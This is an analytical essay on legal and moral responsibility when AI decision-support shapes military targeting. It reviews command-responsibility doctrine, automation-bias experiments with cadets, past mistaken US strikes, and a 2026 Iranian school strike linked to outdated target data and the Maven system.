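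Extending command responsibility to developers and procurement officers also raises a problem of control. A colonel can switch the software off and commands the people who use it. A developer can change the code but cannot order an analyst to check a name, and a procurement officer may have no power over the code or the analyst once the contract is signed. The Čelebići judges warned against convicting people whose link of control was "absent or too remote", and they required civilian superiors to have a degree of control similar to that of military commanders.

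Many developers are civilians, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a stricter knowledge test for superiors who are not military commanders. These superiors must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The "should have known" standard, which Scharf and Bazzy hope will make people more careful, would not apply to those developers.

Judges who adopted the proposal in a pending case would also be applying it to people who could not have known about it when they acted. In the ICTY's 2003 decision, the judges held that an established principle can apply to a new situation that "reasonably falls within" it, and on that ground applied command responsibility to civil wars. But they refused to extend the doctrine to crimes committed before a commander took over, because no clear customary rule supported this and they thought any doubt should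 favour the accused.

A digital subordinate commits no crime, whereas the subordinate in a civil war is still a person who does. This weakens a reply Scharf and Bazzy could make, that software is only a new situation. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. "Digital subordinate" is plainly an analogy, though lawyers could dispute whether the ban covers forms of responsibility as well as crimes.

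A legislature could solve both problems by creating an offence that applies only to future conduct, such as keeping a targeting system in use after a warning without testing it. The offence would not require a guilty subordinate, and officers and developers could read the law before they acted.

The article also proposes treating software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convicting the people who knowingly contributed to its errors as accessories. It models this on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel who helped supply the weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga knew that the fighters he armed shared a criminal purpose. The comparison fails for the same reason, because software has no purpose for anyone to know about.

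### Commanders who received a warning

Existing doctrine holds some commanders responsible when they let software errors continue. In each case below, the colonel controls the analysts and changes nothing, and the strikes kill civilians.

| What the analysts knew | What the colonel had | ICTY standard | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their superiors said the list was 99 per cent accurate | The same false figure | Not liable | Not liable |
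| Their superiors said the list was 99 per cent accurate | A report that 26 per cent of names were wrong, which he kept to himself | Not liable as a superior | Not liable as a superior |
| 26 per cent of names were wrong, and they checked none | The same report | Arguable | Probably not liable |
| Particular targets were civilians | A written complaint about this, which he had not read | Liable | Liable |
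| Particular targets were civilians | Nothing, because nobody reviewed their approvals | Not liable | Possibly liable |

Repeated warnings matter most in the third case. After one report of a high error rate, the analysts and the colonel might still have a defence, perhaps that they thought the engineers had fixed the problem. After five reports, each naming civilians who died because of the same fault, that defence is hard to believe. If the analysts receive the reports too, each new one is evidence that they were reckless and that he had notice. But under the strict reading of the Rome Statute, their recklessness is still not a crime, so he could escape liability along with them.

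The second case is disturbing because the colonel protects himself from command responsibility by hiding the report. His analysts remain innocent, so he has no subordinates' crimes to answer for. A court could still consider whether he was reckless himself, and concealing a known danger would be strong evidence that he was. An army could also treat the concealment as a serious disciplinary offence. It could make hiding reports harder by sending every accuracy check to the analysts, the lawyers and the commander at the same time.

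The ICC has relied on superior responsibility in warrants over attacks that harmed civilians. In 2024 it issued warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid, partly because they allegedly failed to control their forces. That November it issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Alongside other charges, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that both men were responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians in Gaza. Israel disputes the court's jurisdiction.

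The International Criminal Court's announcement of its warrants for Israeli leaders did not mention targeting software. The judges wrote that the prosecution's material allowed them to identify only two incidents as intentional attacks on civilians. A strike on a civilian whom an officer honestly mistook for a fighter would not meet that description.

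## Experiments on whether people still judge for themselves

The law excuses many honest mistakes, so it matters how often machine advice leads people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Psychologists first studied this in aviation. In an experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simplified flying task, some of them with a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. The computer was usually right, but when it missed a problem that the instruments showed, students using it often missed the problem too. Students without the computer caught more of these problems. Many students with the computer also followed recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

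Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a schoolteacher because software marked him as a fighter. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, such as not checking whether a house is empty because no warning appeared.

People also make the opposite mistake through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject correct machine advice even with evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give an example in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They write that the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected the ship's computer's correct identification of an Iranian airliner before shooting it down in 1988.

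Better software does not necessarily eliminate automation bias. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An army that halves its software's error rate may therefore reduce wrong approvals by less than half. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work on highly reliable but imperfect systems, in which people made fewer correct decisions when the system recommended a decision than when it only supplied information.

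### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each picture, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most trials they then received advice, which the experimenters attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had done the same task in a 2022 survey in nine countries.

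The main results come from the five easier pictures, where people could work out the answer from what they saw. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, and members of the public in 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also give estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, respectively, adjusted for age, sex, accuracy in practice, trust in AI and knowledge of it using a statistical model.

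The adjusted estimates are about twice as high as the raw rates, mainly because the model uses only trials in which the AI's advice was wrong. The raw rates divide the errors by all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone.

| How to count the errors | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Times someone switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
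| Share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% of 516 | 9.0% of 1,592 |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% of 258 | 18.0% of 796 |
| Model's estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The third row is a rough calculation, but it is close to the model's results. The adjusted figures are more useful for targeting, where the question is what an officer does when the software is wrong. But they are uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets.

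Even these figures probably understate how easily wrong advice overturns a right answer, because people whose first answer was already wrong had no right answer to give up. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, cadets who began with the right answer abandoned it about 10 per cent of the time, and members of the public about 35 per cent. Random guessing would get half of the aircraft right, so many of the public may have been guessing, and it is reasonable to take advice when guessing. However, the difference between the groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores.

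The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. But they count advice as followed only when a participant switched to it, so a cadet who had the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed apparently counts as having rejected the advice. The totals fit this reading. If half the advice was right, the cadets "rejected" 229 of about 258 correct recommendations, which is implausible for people who were usually right themselves. In most of those 229 cases, the cadet probably saw no need to change a correct answer. The researchers concede that they cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer with this measure. Their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is therefore weakly supported.

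Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but they do not claim to have proved it. One of their results counts against the simplest version of this explanation. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice in the statistical model. Something else about the cadets may have mattered, such as their general training in decision-making, the academy's selection of students, or their greater interest in a task about enemy aircraft.

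The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told that it was still undergoing them. The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. A record of testing is normally a good reason to trust a system, but in this experiment the description did not indicate accuracy, because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. A superior who falsely tells his analysts that a target list is 99 per cent accurate may therefore mislead the well-trained ones most.

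The experiment has other limits. The cadets were students in an introductory course, not experienced officers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The researchers gathered the two samples three years apart, and 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample. No lives were at stake, even in the task's fictional scenario. The design also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The results therefore do not show how the cadets would respond to software that fails to show a family in a house, which may be as dangerous as software that marks the wrong man.

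### When people cannot check the advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of simulated drone strikes, had much more alarming results. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol that marked enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, and the experimenters had reminded them that errors could kill children.

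In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In the second, which ran online with 423 participants, they reversed it in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. In more than 60 per cent of cases, participants also reversed their decision about whether to fire. They were less willing to change their minds if they had first judged that the people in the image were civilians.

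When the robot agreed with people, they almost always kept their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the robot had no information about the right answer. An officer who already suspects a man may likewise treat a flag from the software as corroboration. Because she never changes her mind, a measure that counts only changed answers would not record her mistake.

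Holbrook and colleagues tested no trained personnel, which may explain part of the difference from West Point, but the ability to check was probably more important. The cadets had the aircraft in front of them and a guide to its features, while participants in the drone study had only their memory of an image shown for 650 milliseconds. Those who deferred to the robot had started out less sure of their answers, and in the second experiment participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Following it would have been sensible if that had been true, and they had no way to find out that it was false. An analyst who receives a name and a score without the underlying evidence is in much the same position.

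Experiments in Australia had similar results. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes showing officer cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and asking them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and half of the labels were wrong. In the first round, with 54 cadets, the labels had no significant effect on whether cadets decided correctly. The researchers then blurred the video to make the labels more useful and tested 27 other cadets, with the same result.

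Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues argue in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that this result should caution both optimists, who expect the software to prevent mistakes, and pessimists, who expect it to cause them, because both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. However, the samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and when the video was blurred, the cadets said that wrong labels had harmed their decision in 45 per cent of cases. The clips lasted about 20 seconds, and the hostile behaviour was usually obvious. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, which would happen quickly with software that was wrong half the time. With a system that was wrong once in 20 cases, they would have far fewer chances to notice a mistake and stop trusting it.

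Cadets sometimes judged badly when they relied on their own eyes. The researchers estimate that cadets watching the clearer video made the right decision about 94 per cent of the time when a stranger in military clothing carried a rifle. When the stranger carried an unusually shaped camera, they were right only about 32 per cent of the time, so they usually shot someone who was no threat. Correct labels made no measurable difference. Ignoring software can therefore also kill civilians, and an officer who dismisses a correct warning without looking is as careless as one who accepts a wrong flag without looking.

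Time pressure makes checking harder. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, summarise an experiment in which people accepted or rejected automated advice on assigning unmanned vehicles to missions. Participants noticed fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. The 20 seconds that an officer described to +972 is between the two, but he had to judge whether a man was a fighter, which is much harder. In another experiment, on screening luggage, people performed worse with less time whether or not they had software to help them, so not every rushed mistake is automation bias.

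Participants in both Kahn's and Holbrook's experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice. With a system like Lavender, the analyst sees the software's choice of target first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to think before they receive a recommendation, which reduced excessive trust in a study on planning healthy meals. But their own experiment included a version of this safeguard, and most participants still deferred to the advice, so it is unlikely to be enough where people have no evidence of their own.

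An army could have analysts read a man's file and record their opinion before they see his score. It could also mix in the files of people it knows to be civilians. If analysts approved many of these people as targets, their commanders would know before anyone died that the check was failing.

### How responsible people feel

Researchers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels have studied whether machine advice changes how soldiers experience their decisions. They ask participants how responsible they feel, and they also measure intentional binding, an effect in which the interval between an action and its result seems shorter to people who acted voluntarily. Participants estimate the interval, and a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something oneself. The researchers regard this second measure as better because people may rate their own responsibility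 in a way that makes them look good.

In the 2025 study of time pressure, 36 cadets and officers played drone operators who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without advice from an AI. They then rated their responsibility from −100 to 100. The average was 69.1 with the AI and 75.2 without it, a difference of about 3 per cent of the scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. The partial eta squared was 0.25, meaning that the AI's presence accounted for a quarter of the variation left after removing the effects of other factors. That is large by the usual conventions, but it reflects how consistently ratings fell more than how far they fell.

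Time pressure had an even smaller effect on the average responsibility rating, which was 70.8 when participants had 4 seconds and 73.3 when they had 15 (partial eta squared 0.18). Ratings dropped most clearly in the morally difficult scenarios, in which an attack would kill enemies but endanger civilians. The researchers had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI and so change their decisions. But the only effect they report on how often people attacked came from the type of scenario, so feeling slightly less responsible did not visibly make participants readier to attack.

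In another experiment, reported in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues gave cadets either an aggressive or a conservative AI, and the cadets' decisions in the difficult scenarios did shift with its advice. The cadets rated themselves less responsible with both kinds of AI, but their sense of agency, as measured by the time estimates, rose in the difficult scenarios. The two measures evidently do not track the same thing. A cadet may say that he is less responsible while still experiencing the attack as his own act, so a lower rating may partly be an excuse.

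Military life may also weaken the sense of agency before any machine is involved. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compared junior cadets with civilians. Civilians had a weaker sense of agency when someone ordered them to act than when they chose freely, while junior cadets' sense of agency was similarly weak in both situations. In a later brain-imaging study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone. Neither study involved software, but an officer who rejects a recommendation that his commanders expect him to accept may be in a similar situation.

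Longer contact with a machine does not necessarily make people defer to it. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a person as their adviser on ethical decisions. The advice shifted some cadets' judgments, but most of those cadets moved back after receiving contrary advice. None of the cadets advised by the robot said they had followed it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People do not always notice what has influenced them, so these comments are weaker evidence than the shifts in judgment.

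### Whom other people blame

The public may be more willing than lawyers to blame a machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* surveyed people in the United States, Japan and Germany about Sparrow's case of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Many were willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. Despite the apparent conflict, this result and Elish's account, in which the nearest operator absorbs the blame, could both be true, because Sparrow's aircraft chose its own target while Elish's operators were at the controls. An officer who approves a recommendation is closer to Elish's operators, and the public would probably blame her more than the people working with an autonomous weapon.

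How designers present software can also affect who gets blamed. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a simulation in which 32 people guided aircraft past enemy fire with recommendations from a virtual agent. Both the agent's apparent rank and its likeness to a human affected how much people blamed it. Neither has anything to do with who made the decision, so public blame is a poor guide to who deserves it.

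Some people use machines to avoid feeling guilty. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people divided money and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. People who usually care about others were more likely to involve it, apparently because acting selfishly would otherwise have troubled them more. The stakes were trivial compared with a strike, and handing over a decision differs from taking advice, as an officer does with a target recommendation. Still, officers who care about others might also be glad to have a machine recommendation to point to.

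### What the findings mean for each view

The results give some support to the view that responsibility stays with the commander. On that view, software is one more fallible adviser, and the West Point cadets treated it roughly that way, changing their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst. Wolff's dissertation on civilians facing moral dilemmas also found that advice from AI and from people had comparable influence. The cadets resisted most wrong advice when they could check it, so human approval can be a real decision. But the view also applies to officers who cannot check the advice, and the drone experiments suggest that most people in that position will defer. Holding such an officer solely responsible would punish her for deferring, which her superiors could have predicted.

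The predictability of these errors counts against the view that no one may be to blame. No one can predict which wrong recommendation an analyst will accept, but researchers have known since the 1990s that people accept some of them and overlook what the machine does not mention. A commander who gives analysts only a score and 20 seconds to judge it, with no evidence, therefore cannot plausibly claim to be surprised by their mistakes.

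The lower ratings in Brussels give some support to the view that machine advice dilutes responsibility, but the drop was small and concerned feelings. A person can play the central part in an action and still not feel in control of it, as *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out. The view is better supported by how much depended on other people's choices. The experimenters decided whether participants could check the advice, how long they had, and whether the AI leaned towards attack. In an army, senior officers and software designers make those choices.

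Training is another of those choices. If it explains the whole difference between the cadets and the public, an army that skips it accepts about ten additional errors for every 100 wrong recommendations. The experiment does not prove that training caused the difference, but even if West Point simply selects more careful people, the army is still responsible for whom it assigns to the task. The states that endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration have already accepted the need for such training, so their commanders can hardly claim that they were not warned.

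Training also leaves analysts with less of an excuse. An analyst who has practised spotting the software's mistakes, and still approves an attack on a man whose file shows that he teaches at a school, is much more to blame than an analyst whom nobody warned.

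## Who answered for past strikes that went wrong

The claim that machine recommendations weaken responsibility has to be judged against earlier practice, and armies rarely punished anyone for a mistaken attack before they had such software. Five well-known American cases give a rough baseline.

| Mistake | Source of the error | What people checked | Official finding | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
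| Iranian airliner, 1988 (290 dead) | Ship's crew misread correct radar data | Transponder signals, and radio calls that got no reply | Stress and the expectation of an attack | None |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 (3 dead) | Wrong coordinates | Databases with the same gap | A chain of errors | One dismissal, six reprimands |
| Two friendly aircraft over Iraq, 2003 (3 dead) | Patriot software classed them as missiles | Very little; one crew had about a minute | Faults in software, training and procedures | None known |
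| Kunduz hospital, 2015 (42 dead) | Aircrew chose a building by its description | Coordinates, which they then disregarded | Breach of the law of war, but unintentional | 16 people disciplined, no criminal charges |
| Car in Kabul, 2021 (10 dead) | Analysts misread an aid worker's errands | About eight hours of drone video | Confirmation bias, no breach of the law | None |

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook it for a fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff. Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. The crew misread correct data. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe this as rejecting the computer's correct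 identification, which is less exact because Aegis supplied the height and the code but the crew made the identification.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, also recommended better displays, since the ship's large screens did not show altitude. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, set aside a proposed letter of censure for one officer, and the Navy later decorated the captain for his time in command.

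During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border killed two British airmen because the software had misclassified their Tornado as a radar-seeking missile. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as it changed course. Ten days later, another Patriot crew killed an American pilot whose Hornet the software had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

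The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software, and that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. With so many friendly planes and so few real targets, even a low rate of misclassification would eventually kill someone. For the same reason, software that screens a population with few fighters will put many civilians on its target list.

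The Kunduz strike led to the most punishments. An American gunship crew was looking for an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had seized. The crew had taken off early without the list of protected sites. After a missile threat pushed the aircraft off its planned orbit, the coordinates led them to an empty field. They looked for a building that fitted the description and chose a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. When the aircraft returned to its orbit, the targeting system lined up with the correct building, but the crew stayed with the hospital. They also radioed its coordinates to a headquarters that had the list of protected sites, and nobody there noticed the match.

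US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, responded with reprimands, counselling and removals from command. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an independent inquiry and did not get one. Still, the military disciplined many people for the strike, so people can still be held responsible when the work is divided among many.

The Pentagon used the division of work as a reason to punish nobody for the Kabul strike. Analysts had followed a white Toyota and mistaken the water containers in it for explosives. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine others, seven of them children. A Pentagon spokesman later blamed a breakdown in process and denied negligence or misconduct. No machine recommendation is known to have played a part.

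These five cases were famous, so they probably overstate how often anyone answered for a mistake. In 2021 Azmat Khan of The New York Times published more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. None recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. If that was typical, machine recommendations could hardly lower the rate of punishment, though they could still affect how many mistakes become known.

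### The morning of the Minab strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") primary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that used to belong to it. The New York Times (2026) studied satellite images and reported that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were gone, there were three public entrances, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

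The United States and Israel began the war on Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran. Teachers in Minab heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 and telephoned parents to collect their children. The provincial governor put the strike on the school at about 10:45. One father gave a later time in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). He said he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit.

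The time between the missiles matters for responsibility because a long enough gap might have let someone call off the later ones. In Just Security, Orenstein describes three missiles, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had gathered the pupils after the first. He writes that she also began calling parents after the first impact, which would have taken minutes. But the Associated Press reports that the school called parents because of the news from Tehran, and the father remembered only five or ten seconds between the first blast and the next two. If he is right, nobody could have reassessed the target between missiles, and the decision that mattered came before launch. The Associated Press could not establish how many munitions hit the school itself.

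Published death tolls vary.

| Source | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including an unborn child | 120 |
| Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths | 157 identified by name, possibly up to 168 | 123 of those identified |
| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reports it | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports it | 182 | 168 |
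| American senators' letter, July | At least 175 | About 120 |

Airwars has the best-supported figure because it matched names to identities. CNN's version of the Iranian toll may be a mistake, since the other reports of state media gave 168 as the total. Many reports call the Minab school a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

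### How the school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. The Washington Post's sources thought that CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the DIA was probably responsible for updating the school's entry. The New York Times reported that the DIA's "target coding" still marked the building as military when it reached CENTCOM. One person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the school was on the target list because the military had identified it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether the missile had missed the depot or the planners had mistaken the school for it.

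According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter signed by 25 members and citing press reports, an American analyst wrote in 2019 that the naval site appeared to have become a school. But the analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the database planners use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times but never updated that database.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes the database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and a congressional watchdog criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. A US official separately told the Associated Press about the analyst's discovery, so that part of the account does not come from one newspaper alone.

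The evidence for the reported warnings is thinner. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN's sources as saying that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) is not independent confirmation because it relays the same CNN reporting, though it adds that the target-development software itself carried repeated alerts to reverify old intelligence.

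If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew that some entries were old, but not necessarily that this building was a school. How much that counts against them depends partly on how many targets carried the alert. If nearly every entry did, the commanders knew they had a bad list, much like the general with the 26 per cent error rate. If only a few did, it would have been easy to check those first.

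Optional vetting by the intelligence agencies was another chance to catch the mistake. A former senior intelligence official called skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign unthinkable, according to The Decoder. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for the vetting. No one has established who approved the school as a target. A three-star commander usually makes that decision, according to The Washington Post.

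The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such errors. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme to reduce civilian harm. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had shrunk the office before the Iran war, which stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. The office already knew the lists were out of date. The failure in Kunduz was different, because the aircrew did not have the list.

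### Whether the pace explains the mistake

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, according to former officials, the AI systems largely worked as programmed and the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

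The pace of the strikes is a poor excuse for this strike, because the building could not move and planners had weeks to look at it. Checking 1,000 fixed targets for half an hour each would take 63 people one eight-hour day. The actual list was longer, since hundreds of locations were added shortly before the war, and experienced staff were scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that he could barely find people to do it in 2017. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Commanders chose the campaign's start date and the number of targets for its first day, so a shortage of analysts was a reason to strike fewer targets.

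### What part the software played

According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance as the Pentagon planned the war. The American version used Anthropic's language model Claude. None of this proves that Maven proposed the school. A former senior defence official warned the newspaper against assuming so. The United States had drawn up targets in Iran for decades, he said, and he would have been surprised if the building was not already on a list.

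In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed people for the mistake. The impression that AI was to blame comes mostly from Bloomberg's reporting that the Pentagon's unreleased review listed overreliance on AI among the causes. DeCamp and others have repeated this finding, but their articles add little evidence because they trace back to the same outlet.

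These accounts can be reconciled, since overreliance on software is a human error. The staff may have accepted a target because it appeared in Maven with coordinates and a rank, though the software had only copied an old DIA entry. Orenstein raises this possibility when he writes that AI may have "laundered" the error by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. If so, Maven did not misidentify anything, but its users mistook a copied entry for independent confirmation, as the reviewers did before the Belgrade bombing.

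The case against the software, and against whoever approved its use, would be stronger if Maven had raised the school's priority or chosen it from a longer list of old sites. The people who entered the data would then share responsibility with those who decided how Maven ranked targets. Maven's records should show whether it did either, including when the entry arrived, what the software added to it, and who opened the file, but the Pentagon has not published them.

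Software might also have prevented the mistake. Some targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggested automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. The Washington Post found that Google Earth images from as early as 2017 showed an outdoor play area at the school. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies rarely get tools to protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

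### The inquiry nobody has published

Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to the Bloomberg investigation that DeCamp cites. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, and these pointed to the same conclusion. Stewart and Ali date the first press report of probable American responsibility to 5 March. The military then opened a formal investigation, and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that it would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike.

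A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and delivered a report in April. On 19 May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Senators tried in June to block Hegseth's travel money until he submitted the findings, and in a July letter they gave him a week to hand over the full report. In mid-October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released it.

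Nobody outside the government can therefore say whether the investigators named anyone. The military has announced no punishment. Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. In the summer he said he did not think the United States had done it, then acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible. The most direct attempt to hold an individual to account is a resolution to impeach Hegseth, partly over the school, which the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced in September. A UN fact-finding group is also investigating, according to Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school*, but it will not have the American interviews and logs unless Washington shares them.

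CNN's sources also said that by early July CENTCOM had not ordered a third-stage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The analysts almost always do one after a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, but one of the sources said that both could have been done at the same time. The sources added that CENTCOM had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, though commanders still bombing Iran could have learned from them.

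The sources also said that a third-stage DIA assessment in 2025 contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and that the agency's director later lost his job. This helps explain the reluctance, since officers who had seen it happen would have had little reason to volunteer a thorough review.

### Investigations of strikes in Gaza

Israel has investigated many strikes in Gaza, but there is no known published finding on whether a machine recommendation led to any of them. The army's fact-finding body examines unusual incidents and passes its conclusions to the military advocate general, who decides whether to open a criminal case. Investigators may not always be able to tell where a target came from, because the army's reports to top commanders reportedly left this out.

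The quickest known disciplinary action followed the killing of seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024. Drone operators had wrongly believed that a gunman was in the workers' cars. Within days the army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three others, saying that they had broken its orders. No one has reported that a machine recommendation was involved. The victims included citizens of several allied countries, whose governments demanded answers, and the army could identify the rule that had been broken and who had broken it. Either condition would seldom be met when a strike based on a machine's score kills a Palestinian family at home.

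In 2025 Action on Armed Violence, a London research group, reviewed 52 Israeli military investigations into alleged abuses in Gaza and elsewhere, all reported in the English-language press since October 2023. One had ended in a prison sentence, for mistreating detainees. The army had closed 88 per cent without finding fault or left them unresolved. These figures are rough because the group counted only cases that reached the press, and some were still open.

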